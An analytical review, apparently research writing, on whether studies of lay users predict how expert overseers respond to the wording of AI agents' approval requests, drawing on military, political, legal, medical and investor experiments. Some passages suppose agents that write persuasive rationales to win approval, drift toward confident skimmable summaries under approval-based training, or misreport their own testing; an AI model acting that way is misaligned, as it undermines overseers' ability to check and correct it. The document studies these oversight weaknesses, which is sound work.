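Responsibility matters here partly because it may make people wary of machines. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) notes that research on algorithm aversion shows people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) criticizes legal and ethical scholars for overlooking this research and often assuming, without evidence, that soldiers will rubber-stamp whatever targets a machine recommends.

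He, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested the assumption in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of a real AI system for choosing military targets and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI system than from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

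This is evidence against rubber-stamping, but it concerns the source of a recommendation, not its wording. A soldier who trusts machines less than people could still find one machine's description more persuasive than another's. The gap between the AI system and the human officers also disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky's team regards the added explanation as an improvement because it led to more thoughtful evaluation. But an AI agent may write the explanation for the action it proposes. If detail overcomes an overseer's reluctance, an agent that supplies persuasive detail may overcome that reluctance even when it is justified.

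On the shrinkage view, the gap for the database deletion should be well below 12 points, perhaps 2 or 3. It should be smallest when an administrator reviews a dangerous action in their own field, and approach the figure for ordinary users when the same administrator reviews something outside it, such as a firewall change. The gap could even reverse, because an overseer who distrusts an AI's praise for its own plan might approve the deletion less often when it is called "routine cleanup" than when it is described plainly.

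Carry-over theorists reject the third premise because they think an expert can judge an action carefully while still accepting the agent's framing. Proponents of the growth view dispute the second premise because they do not believe a person supervising an agent has much real opportunity to check its actions.

### The lay studies understate the problem

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents wear down the people who oversee them. Theirs is a position paper, which draws on earlier research and on users' own accounts and contains no new experiment. They do not compare overseers with the participants in lay studies, so the fifth premise and the conclusion below extend their case:

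1. The overseer of an agent is usually also its user, who wants the task finished and has to answer one request after another, until their attention slackens.
2. Agents produce plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can review them, and present this material on their own terms.
3. Long reliance on agents erodes the skill and awareness that a good review requires.
4. People who are tired, out of practice or unable to check fall back on surface cues, such as fluent writing and a confident plan.
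5. Short studies of lay users contain little of this fatigue, dependence or erosion.

Therefore the wording of a request will sway overseers more than it swayed lay users.

The claim about erosion goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails and they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues call the evidence that this applies to AI agents "emerging". It includes self-reports by developers who find review numbing, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. The essay writers are ordinary users doing an ordinary task, so on this point the growth view relies on the kind of transfer it questions.

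The claim about surface cues has more direct support. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. A developer who reads only the plan is influenced more by the agent's wording than one who reads the code. Parasuraman and Manzey's review also supports this claim, although it is the main support for the carry-over view too. They found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, which is more likely for a developer who interrupts other work to answer a prompt than for a volunteer with one essay to write.

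Mitchell and colleagues add a mechanism that is absent from the experiments on ordinary users. In the studies of writing assistants and chatbots, researchers fixed the model's instructions in advance, but a developer of a working agent may use people's approvals to train the next version. Suppose tired overseers quickly approve any request with a fluent rationale. If the developer counts those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next approvals even quicker. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as overseers approve requests without careful review and the developer measures approval. In the earlier model, *k*, the factor by which a favourable description raises the perceived odds that an action is safe, would then grow from one version of the agent to the next.

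Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, without documenting a case. They propose looking for it by tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer shows signs of fatigue. Most of their other proposed measurements, such as planting known errors or timing reviews, would show whether oversight is working but not whether wording affects it.

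If the growth view is correct, the "routine cleanup" wording should move administrators by more than 12 points, and by more at the end of a long session than at the start. Fatigue should increase the effect of wording as overseers go from checking prompts to skimming them, but eliminate it once they stop reading, because wording cannot sway someone who approves every prompt unread. The unsafe approval rate could be high at the end of the day in either stage, so a high rate alone cannot confirm the growth view.

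Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action partway through a plan. That shows the new task is harder, but not that people can't learn it. They partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that explanations can be wrong or become anchors themselves, and that no interface fully removes the fatigue of a long session.

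Supporters of the shrinkage view would dispute the first three premises for at least some overseers. A database administrator who answers four requests a day, each about a table they maintain, is neither exhausted nor dependent on the agent. Supporters of the carry-over view can accept that the job is tiring and still deny that a short study misses much, because they think even a fresh, attentive reader is easy to sway.

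### Where the views part

The three predictions can all be true of the same person. An administrator may resist a slanted request about their own database in the morning and give in to one about the firewall late in the afternoon. Predicting the effect for overseers in general requires answering four questions.

| | Carry-over view | Shrinkage view | Growth view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What expertise protects against | False claims, but not a slanted framing | Both, within the overseer's own field | Less and less, as reliance on agents erodes it |
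| Whether stakes buy attention | Perhaps, but not awareness of being influenced | Yes | Not through a long run of requests |
| What repetition does | Practice does not remove the effect | Experience teaches people when to trust the system | Attention declines and skills fade |
| Whether checking is possible | Often, but the framing steers what people check | Usually, and overseers have reason to do it | Often not, at the speed agents work |

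The dispute about expertise is partly about different errors. Ziadeh and Knoche, like Kahn and colleagues, ask whether people follow wrong advice, while Requarth asks whether a framing changes how people think about a problem, which can happen even if the advice is right. Experts could show much less automation bias than lay users because they are better at rejecting wrong advice, yet show just as large a suggestion effect because they are no better at resisting a framing. Their protection against wrong advice may also be narrow. Mitchell and colleagues say that experts over-rely on AI especially when a task is slightly outside their field, as when experienced developers use an agent to write in a programming language that is new to them.

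High stakes may make people more reluctant to approve an AI's suggestion without making them more attentive. The soldiers in the targeting experiment distrusted the AI system most when many civilians might be harmed, which suggests that they examined the evidence more closely. But high stakes also raise the confidence that people require before they approve anything. If that brings more decisions close to the threshold for approval, the same mild distrust of machines will turn more approvals into rejections, even if nobody looks harder at the evidence. An experiment would have to record what people look at as well as what they decide to separate the two explanations.

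The views on repetition conflict less if practice with feedback differs from practice without it. The West Point cadets began with practice rounds in which they learned immediately whether they were right. An overseer who approves a deletion may hear nothing unless it goes badly, and even then the complaint may reach somebody else, so repetition gives the overseer little chance to learn which requests deserve suspicion. Volume matters too, and Shereshevsky shares some of the growth view's worry about it. He contrasts a human process that finds a hundred military targets in a year with an AI system that could produce fifty in a day. He fears that armies will carry out far more lawful strikes, not that officers will stop paying attention, but making fifty decisions a day is also a very different job from making two a week.

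The overseer's ability to check the action may matter most, because the shrinkage view depends on it to an extent that its supporters' evidence can't establish. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in rounds where participants could verify the answer by comparing a picture of an aircraft with a guide. Their result may therefore hold for the database deletion, which an administrator can easily check, but not for a long script.

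## How well experiments on the public predict professionals in other fields

Political scientists want to know how ministers, officials and officers make decisions, but such people are few and busy, so most experiments use students or paid members of the public. Some researchers have run paired experiments on both groups, which show how well the public's responses would have predicted the professionals'.

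### Politicians and the public

Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) collects 162 treatment effects from 26 studies. Each study randomly assigned treatments and compared ordinary people with a political elite, such as current or former politicians, civil servants or military officers.

For each treatment, Kertzer compared its average effect on the elite with its average effect on the public. If reading an argument raises support for a policy by 10 points among voters and 6 among politicians, the gap is 4 points. He then tested whether each gap was larger than chance would explain. With 162 tests at the usual 5% level, about eight would be significant even if no real gap existed, so he also applied a standard correction that limits the share of false alarms among the significant results. The correction reduced the number of significant gaps from 39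 (24%) to 19 (11.7%).

The figures for direction look even better. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) summarise Kertzer as finding that over 98% of the effects did not differ in sign between the two groups. It is safer to read this as meaning that the data showed a clear reversal in fewer than 2% of cases. The two estimates probably didn't fall on the same side of zero 98% of the time, because most of the treatments had so little effect that chance alone would often have put the estimates on opposite sides.

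Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, went back to the original studies and preregistered most of their reanalysis. They dropped 23 of the 162 effects because these could not reveal a political difference between elites and the public. Twelve of those came from a single study of newspaper opinion pieces and concerned issues the pieces never mentioned, where nobody expected opinions to change. They then combined similar treatments within each study to make the estimates more precise, which reduced the remaining 139 effects to 90. The share of gaps that were significant after correction rose to 23.3%, almost entirely because of the combining. They still conclude that Kertzer's claim survives these checks.

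Their more serious reservation is that few of the treatments had a significant effect, only 28 on the public and only 30 on the elite. (The paper gives the total as both 139 and 162, though its charts apply these filters after combining, which would make it 90. With any of these totals, most treatments had no significant effect in each group.) A treatment that changes nobody's mind produces effects near zero in both groups, so the lack of a gap between them isn't evidence of how politicians would respond to a treatment that works.

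| Effects counted | Number | Share with a significant gap after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Kertzer's original set | 162 | 12% |
| After exclusions and combining | 90 | 23% |
| Study checked that participants had taken in the treatment | 13 | 46% |
| Significant effect on the public | 28 | 43% |
| Significant effect on the elite | 30 | 63% |
| Treatment does not test a well-established psychological bias | 66 | 30% |

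The row for significant effects on the public matters most for AI suggestions, because the lay experiments on writing assistants and chatbots found effects. Someone starting from a significant lay result should expect a detectable gap about four times in ten, rather than one in ten. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 28 cases, and Guntermann and Lenz warn against drawing strong conclusions from it.

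The 63% in the row for elites probably exaggerates the problem. Many elite samples are small, and in a small sample an effect usually reaches significance only when chance has inflated it. Selecting significant effects therefore also selects large gaps.

Framing and anchoring may transfer better than most treatments. Guntermann and Lenz coded whether each treatment tested a well-established psychological bias, and expected smaller gaps between elites and the public where it did. Their totals imply that before correction, 5 of the 24 such effects differed significantly between the two groups, compared with 27 of the other 66. This is encouraging for predicting how overseers respond to wording, but the category consists of biases already known to affect both groups, so some agreement is built in.

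When professionals do differ from the public, the difference can be important. In one study in the collection, ordinary people expected a candidate who supports political violence to lose votes, while politicians, if anything, thought that supporting it might help. A researcher who sampled only the public would have wrongly predicted the direction of the politicians' answers.

Kertzer also compared attitudes outside experiments, using surveys of American foreign policy leaders and the public between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' attitudes ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 across years, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic characteristics. Much of the apparent effect of being a policymaker therefore came from demographic differences between policymakers and the public. Guntermann and Lenz found a similar correlation, 0.87, between the answers of elites and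 the public in the experiments' control groups, without any adjustment. These correlations describe the groups' attitudes without a treatment, which could still change them by different amounts.

### Members of parliament and automated nuclear threats

An average over many topics can hide the topics on which the public predicts professionals poorly. Earlier studies had reported relatively large gaps between elites and the public on nuclear weapons, so in October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz repeated an experiment on the British public, this time with 117 members of the UK parliament.

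Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. They then read that Putin had explicitly threatened a nuclear launch if NATO did so. In one variant he kept control of the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected an attack. The members of parliament read both variants in random order, but each member of the public read just one.

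The explicit threat made both groups think a nuclear launch was more likely. In the first public study, of 800 people, the share who thought a launch more likely than not rose from 35% to 56%. Among the members of parliament, the average estimate of the probability rose from about 34% by 3.6 points when Putin kept control and by 4.5 points when the system was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the effects on members as moderate, especially compared with those on the public.

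Automation itself affected the public's views much more than those of members of parliament. In the first public study, it raised the perceived probability of a launch by 12.3 points and the perceived risk of an accidental launch by more than 13. Among members of parliament, the differences were 0.6 and 1.6 points, neither significant. The small sample is unlikely to explain this, because each member answered under every condition, which made the comparison precise enough to detect a shift of 3.6 points. A shift of 12 would almost certainly have shown up.

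Different wording may explain some of the gap. Participants in the first public study read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, while the members read a milder version without that sentence. But in a second public study, about 1,060 participants read the milder version and still found the automated threat significantly more credible.

The pattern changed on the question of what Britain should do. Members of parliament were about 9 points less likely to support defying the automated threat than the one Putin controlled. In the second public study, that difference was not significant. An analyst working from the public's answers would have predicted that automation would change the members' estimates but might not change their choices. Instead, it changed their choices but not their estimates. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation may have made members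 less sure of their estimates, or given them a reason for backing down that they could defend to voters. The second explanation would apply only to people who have to answer for a decision.

The experiment shows that, with the same people and scenario, a result from the public can keep its direction among professionals in one comparison and nearly disappear in another. It doesn't measure the effect of a suggestion, because it varied a fact about the scenario (who controls the launch).

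### Doctors, judges and traders

Other researchers have tested professionals on problems from their own field. McNeil and colleagues (1982) came closest to a pure test of wording in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. They asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with various chronic conditions to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some read the outcomes as probabilities of living and others as probabilities of dying. Both descriptions give the same information, since a 10% chance of dying is a 90% chance of living.

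Physicians, students and patients all found surgery substantially more attractive when the description gave the probability of living rather than of dying. This is probably because some patients die during or soon after an operation, and a description in terms of deaths draws attention to that risk. Medical training did not prevent the framing effect. However, the physicians were choosing treatment for themselves as imaginary patients, so the study left out most of the conditions of medical work, such as a professional duty to the patient and colleagues and records to consult.

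The research on sentencing put legal professionals in a role closer to their own. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews experiments that Englich ran with Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, including the dice study that Requarth uses as an example. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They also read the relevant law and a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. Although they were told that the demand was a random number, they gave longer sentences after the higher demand.

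In the dice study, junior lawyers rolled the dice that set the demand at three or nine months, so they knew where the number came from. Most (79%) said the result was not relevant to their decision, but these lawyers too gave longer sentences when the demand was nine months.

Anchors can have a large effect on the sentences judges give. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe an experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded either 12 or 34 months. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, a little more than a third of the 22-month difference between the demands.

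In these studies, anchoring biased experienced judges' sentences as much as junior lawyers', and the judges were more certain of theirs. Even defence lawyers, whose job is to oppose the prosecutor, moved their recommendations towards the prosecutor's demand, apparently without noticing. This suggests that an overseer who sets out to be sceptical of an agent may still be swayed by the risk score at the top of its request.

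Professionals may also misjudge how easily other people are swayed. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026) found in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* that elites underestimated how much the public responds to cues from international organisations. Asking overseers how easily they are swayed compared with other people is therefore no substitute for testing both groups.

The sentencing studies don't establish how large the effect is in an ordinary courtroom, where judges see several numbers. According to a synthesis of the legal research quoted in Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*, having several salient numbers seems to limit anchoring. Analyses of real court files show that judges give heavy weight to the prosecution's request, but prosecutors request harsher sentences for worse crimes, so this correlation is a weaker test of anchoring than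 the dice experiments. The experiments also compared experienced lawyers with less experienced ones, so they provide little evidence about how either group compares with the public.

Professionals can be more prone to a bias than lay people. Michael Haigh and John List compared traders from the Chicago Board of Trade with students in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (2005). Myopic loss aversion is the tendency to take fewer risks when one sees results often, because frequent results reveal more losses and people dislike a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. The traders showed this bias more strongly than the students. The task was an experimental bet, not their daily trading, so they may show less of the bias at work.

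Expertise did not remove the effect in any of these experiments. They became classics partly because people were surprised that professionals had the same biases as everyone else, and an experiment in which doctors ignored the framing might have attracted less attention. These experiments therefore show that such effects can occur in professionals, but not how often. Kertzer's collection is a better guide to how often they occur, because he gathered pairs of experiments whether or not their results were surprising.

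### Why "no significant gap" is weak evidence of equality

A significance test can fail to find a gap because the two groups respond alike or because the study is too small to detect one, and studies of professionals are usually small.

Suppose that a favourable description of an unsafe action raises the share of lay users who approve it from 30% to 45%, and the share of experts from 30% to 37.5%. The wording moves lay users by 15 points and experts by 7.5, so the experts are half as easy to sway. The gap that a study has to detect is

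(45 − 30) − (37.5 − 30) = 7.5 percentage points, or 0.075.

The experiment has four cells, one for each combination of group and wording. If each person makes one decision, the variance of a single answer in a cell is p(1 − p), where p is the share who approve. That is 0.210 for each of the two neutral cells, 0.2475 for lay users with the favourable wording and 0.234 for experts with the favourable wording. These variances add up to 0.902, so with n people in each cell, the standard error of the gap (how far chance typically moves the estimate) is √(0.902 / n).

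A study has 80% power if it would detect the gap in four out of five attempts. At the 5% significance level, this requires the true gap to be 2.8 standard errors wide (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the power). Solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × 0.902 / 0.075² ≈ 1,257.

The study therefore needs about 1,250 people per cell, or 5,000 in total, half of them experts. Detecting the lay effect alone would take only 160 people per cell. Comparing the lay and expert effects takes nearly eight times as many because the gap between them is half the size of the lay effect, which quadruples the number needed, and because the comparison combines the chance error of four cells instead of two, which doubles it again.

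Adding lay participants can't make up for a shortage of experts. Even if researchers knew the lay effect exactly, they would still need about 620 experts per cell to reliably detect that experts are half as easy to sway. A study with 50 experts and 500 lay users per cell, a respectable size in most professions, would have about a 12% chance of detecting that gap. In Kertzer's collection, 76% of the gaps were not significant before correction, which is compatible with many real differences in effect size as well as with none.

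Reporting the range of gaps that the data allow is more informative. In the study with 50 experts per cell, the 95% confidence interval extends about 19 points either side of the estimate. If the estimated gap were zero, the data would still be consistent with experts being unaffected by the wording or being swayed more than twice as much as lay users. Even the study with 5,000 people would have a margin of about 5 points.

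Repeated decisions reduce the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because some people approve more readily than others. Twelve answers from one lenient reviewer contain less information than one answer from each of twelve reviewers. Let *m* be the number of decisions per person and *r* the correlation between two decisions by the same person. If each person sees only one wording, the number of people per cell becomes

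1,257 × [1 + (m − 1) × r] / m.

With twelve decisions per person and a correlation (r) of 0.2, the study needs about 335 experts per cell, or 670 in total. Without the correlation, it would need 105 per cell. Adding more decisions helps less and less, because the number per cell cannot fall below 1,257 × r, or about 250.

Showing every person both wordings, attached to different requests, is better. A lenient reviewer is then lenient in both conditions, so subtracting one condition's results from the other's cancels out the leniency. The number of people in each group becomes 1,257 × (1 − r) / (m / 2), or about 170.

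| Design | Experts needed | Lay users needed |
|---|---|---|
| One decision per person | about 2,500 | about 2,500 |
| Twelve decisions, all with the same wording | about 670 | about 670 |
| Twelve decisions, six with each wording | about 170 | about 170 |

Schwartz and Horowitz used this kind of design for the members of parliament, citing research that found standard errors 20% to 58% smaller than when each person sees one condition. The number in the last row holds only if the wording affects everyone within a group equally. If susceptibility varies with a standard deviation of 15 points, the number rises to about 230. Participants who see both wordings may also guess the purpose of the study. A paired experiment on approval requests is still feasible with a few hundred professionals, but fifty making one decision each would be far too few.

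Even in a large study, whether the wording affects experts and lay users equally depends on how the effect is measured. In the example above, the favourable wording raises lay users' approval rate from 30% to 45%, which multiplies their odds of approving by 1.9. Suppose the experts are more careful and approve only 10% of the unsafe actions under the neutral wording. If the favourable wording also multiplies their odds by 1.9, their approval rate rises to 17.5%. The effect on both groups is then equal in odds, but the experts' rise of 7.5 points is half the lay users'. The strong correlation between control groups suggests that this complication was usually small in the political experiments. It could matter a lot for approvals, because the main reason to employ experts is that they approve fewer unsafe actions to begin with.

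### What this implies for an approval request

If a company knows only that lay users approve the "routine cleanup" deletion 12 points more often than the plain one, it should presume that its database administrators are also more likely to approve the "routine cleanup" version. Clear reversals were rare in Kertzer's collection, and the physicians, judges and traders all showed the bias being tested.

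On this record, the company has much less reason to use 12 points in its forecast of next year's bad approvals. Members of parliament barely responded to a detail that moved the public by 12 points, while the traders showed a stronger bias than the students. If the company needs a figure before anyone has tested its administrators, it should use a range from near zero to above 12 points. None of these professionals was weighing a recommendation from a machine, which they might trust more or less than a prosecutor's demand.

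## Whether training and expertise reduce the pull of AI advice

In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues gave cadets and comparable members of the public the same task and AI advice. The study is the closest so far to a paired experiment on trained overseers and AI advice.

### Cadets and the public on the same task

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked whether each one belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. They surveyed the public partly because they saw no reason why the personnel who identify aircraft would do it differently. In May 2025, they and Samotin ran the same experiment on 236 cadets from a compulsory course and compared them with the 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

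Participants learned to recognise the aircraft by wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds under a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds, with parts of the aircraft obscured. In most rounds an adviser then gave its own identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The software chose at random whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was described as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

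Kahn and colleagues counted it as automation bias when a participant switched to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended. They left out the harder rounds, where nobody could verify the answer. Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of the remaining rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. In a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice accuracy, trust in AI and experience with AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

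The lower percentages seem to count every easy round with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. Dividing the same 20 cadet errors and 143 public errors by only the rounds with wrong advice shows that the AI changed about 8% of the cadets' answers and 18% of the public's in those rounds. These rates are almost the same as the model's, so the adjustment isn't why the model's numbers are twice as high. In the model, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were 0.39 times the public's (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.81). The cadets were probably harder to mislead, but the gap could be modest or very large.

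Kahn and colleagues counted algorithm aversion whenever a participant did not switch to the AI's right answer. The rate was similar in both groups, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures are hard to interpret. If the AI was right in half the rounds, people did not switch in about 90% of the rounds with right advice, and many of them must already have had the right answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

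The cadets switched to the right answer in about 11% of the rounds with correct advice, compared with about 10% for the public, although they probably had fewer mistakes to correct. If they did, they were better than the public at telling good advice from bad, not just more stubborn.

### What else could explain the gap

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2025 | 2022 |
| Country | United States | Nine countries |
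| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Education in science or engineering | 59% | 36% |
| Score for knowledge of AI (0 to 1) | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Accuracy in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The most important difference is practice accuracy. With only two possible answers, 52% is about what people would score by guessing. Someone who is guessing has no useful judgement to give up, so following the AI's advice may be sensible. The study therefore largely compares people who could do the task with people who could not.

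Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice accuracy, and the gap remained. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. A person who would get 80% right in the long run scores 60% or less about a quarter of the time. The adjustment therefore removes only part of the difference in skill, and the rest can look like an effect of military training.

Skill at the task matters for oversight too, since a database administrator knows more about deletions than a member of the public does. The gap therefore supports the shrinkage view for requests in the overseer's own field. It gives weaker support to the claim that training people to work with AI protects them, because in the model neither experience with AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice. The gap was associated with being a cadet, so it could reflect selection, motivation, skill, nationality or the year of the survey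 as well as any training.

The three-year difference may matter too, because AI tools became much more familiar in that time. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That shows the task was equally hard in both years, but people may still have responded differently to an adviser labelled as AI. The cadets were also students who volunteered for a 12-minute survey in return for a small course bonus. Officers who have worked with these systems for ten years might be either more careful or more complacent than the cadets.

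Despite these weaknesses, the comparison is a reason for caution about using the public as a stand-in for trained users. The young, educated part of Horowitz and Kahn's public sample followed wrong advice about twice as often as the cadets did, although Horowitz and Kahn had expected no difference on this task.

### A label that influenced only the cadets

Most of the West Point results concern whether people follow wrong advice. One comparison comes closer to measuring a suggestion effect. In it, the adviser was described as either extensively tested or still being tested. The software set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the description was no guide to whether the advice was right.

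Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was not. The matched public changed theirs in 11.7% and 11.4%. The description therefore raised the rate by 3.9 percentage points among cadets and 0.3 among the public. The 3.6-point difference between these effects has a standard error of about 1.4 if every round is treated as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

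Here the trained group was easier to sway with words. The result needs some caution because the rates combine human and AI advisers, and the paper's summary tables show overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text. In the full sample of 9,000, which included older and less educated people, the label made a significant difference, so the result doesn't show that lay people ignore such labels.

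Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a strength. West Point teaches cadets to base their confidence in a system on evidence of its reliability, and a tested system usually deserves more confidence than an untested one. The cadets could not have known that the label was meaningless. In terms of the earlier model of approvals, they gave the words "extensive testing" a *k* above 1, which would be correct almost anywhere outside this experiment.

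The same habit could be a weakness when an AI system describes its own work. Suppose the agent that wants to delete 41,200 rows adds, "I tested this on a copy of the table and no program failed." This may persuade a database administrator more than a lay user, because the administrator knows to ask for such a test. If the agent ran the test badly or on the wrong copy, the administrator could then be more easily misled, despite being better qualified to judge the deletion. Training could therefore make overseers less likely to be swayed by bare recommendations but more likely to be swayed by claims about evidence.

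No one has tested this directly. In the West Point study the researchers wrote the label, whereas an overseer may discount what an agent writes about its own work. An approval system could avoid the problem by running the test itself and attaching the result, so the administrator does not have to rely on the agent's account.

### Professionals working with compromised agents

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, report a result seemingly opposite to the main West Point one. They had 303 people complete everyday and professional tasks with AI agents that the researchers had secretly compromised, then asked whether anything in the agents' output had seemed unusual. When given only a general disclaimer at the start, domain professionals noticed a problem in 6.8% of cases and general users in 9.6%. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox" and suggest that specialists judge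 the quality of an agent's output but assume the agent worked properly.

The data do not establish a paradox. There were 69 professionals and 114 general users in this condition. If each person counts as one observation, the gap of 2.8 points has a standard error of

√(0.068 × 0.932 / 69 + 0.096 × 0.904 / 114) ≈ 0.041,

or about 4 points. A gap smaller than its own standard error is well within what chance produces.

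The published rates fit a count of tasks better than a count of people. Each person did three tasks, and 14 of 207 tasks is 6.8%, while 33 of 342 is 9.6%. Treating the tasks as fully independent understates the standard error, because one person's three answers are related. Even with that assumption, the standard error falls only to about 2.4 points, and the gap between the rates is still not significant.

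Li and colleagues point out that professionals also did worse than general users in the two conditions with stronger warnings, at 18.4% against 21.5% and 22.2% against 26.5%. If expertise made no difference, all three gaps would favor general users about one time in eight. The combined gap is about 3 points with a standard error of about 2, again on the generous assumption. The largest difference they highlight is in a programming task, where no professionals and 8.1% of general users noticed a problem. So few people did each task that the 8.1% is probably about three people. The group sizes are also uncertain, because the text describes three groups of about 100 and the tables show groups of 183, 60 and 60.

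In a related and statistically stronger result, people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed problems in 4.6% of cases, compared with 10.7% for everyone else (p = 0.003). However, if that test also treated tasks as independent, the result is less certain than the p-value suggests. A higher degree also isn't the same as expertise in the task. Even the "domain professionals" were defined by advanced skill in IT or programming, so they may not have been experts in the study's medical or recruitment tasks.

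The study is still evidence against a strong version of the view that training and expertise shrink the pull of AI advice. With a standard error of 4 points, the data are hard to reconcile with professionals having an advantage of more than about 5 points over general users in noticing problems. General users missed most problems, and any benefit from technical expertise was too small for professionals to catch most of them. However, participants were trying to finish a task and were not asked to authorise an action, so an overseer who stops to read a request might notice more. The study also measured noticing, which is a different outcome from approving.

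### Experienced investors

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) used a decision with no right answer, so following the AI's advice could not count as an error. The researchers asked 240 Americans who had already invested in shares to rank three real but anonymous pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. Participants then discussed the companies with a chatbot, which argued for a ranking assigned in advance regardless of what they thought, and ranked the companies again.

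Participants who rated themselves as advanced or expert investors shifted less towards the chatbot's ranking. Of these 88 people, 38.6% changed their ranking, compared with 52.0% of the 152 beginners and intermediates. They moved an average of 0.96 points towards the chatbot's ranking, out of a maximum of 4, compared with 1.40 for the others. That is about a third less, but the data are consistent with anything from almost no reduction to about 60%. Neither difference remained significant after Rahman and colleagues corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

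Less experienced investors did still feel more influenced by the chatbot than experienced ones, and they gained more confidence from the conversation. They seem to have been right about the influence, unlike the estate agents in Requarth's example, who mostly denied being anchored.

The experienced investors also gave the chatbot higher scores for moral trust, which covers qualities such as being ethical and sincere (5.46 against 4.75 out of 7). Their trust in its performance was not reliably higher. A company therefore can't assume that an overseer who expresses trust in an agent is the one most likely to follow it.

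This study also has the best test of wording among the comparisons of experts and novices here. For half the participants, the chatbot tied its arguments to their circumstances, such as occupation, income or stage of life. The recommendation and the facts about the companies stayed the same. This tailoring raised the share of participants who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, a suggestion effect of 24 points.

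If expertise protects people from wording, the tailoring should have had less effect on the experienced investors. Rahman and colleagues found no reliable evidence that it did. But with only 44 experienced investors in each condition, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' effects is about 13 points. If tailoring swayed experienced investors half as much as the others, the gap would be about 12 points, which this study would usually miss. The study suggests that experts may resist an AI's advice somewhat better, but leaves open whether they are any better at resisting its wording.

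Self-rated expertise is also a weak measure, because confident people may both call themselves experts and stick to their first answer. Rahman and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

### Radiologists with different experience

Medical imaging studies measure experience more clearly. The best-known experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

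Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with a commercial AI system and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The system raised a false alarm on half the scans. In the AI-assisted readings, the radiologists had to look at the system's marks before the original images. Overseers usually work in the same order, seeing an agent's account before the evidence.

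| Experience | Dratsch: correct ratings when AI was right | Dratsch: correct ratings when AI was wrong | Kim: certain there was no aneurysm, without AI | Kim: certain there was no aneurysm, with false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

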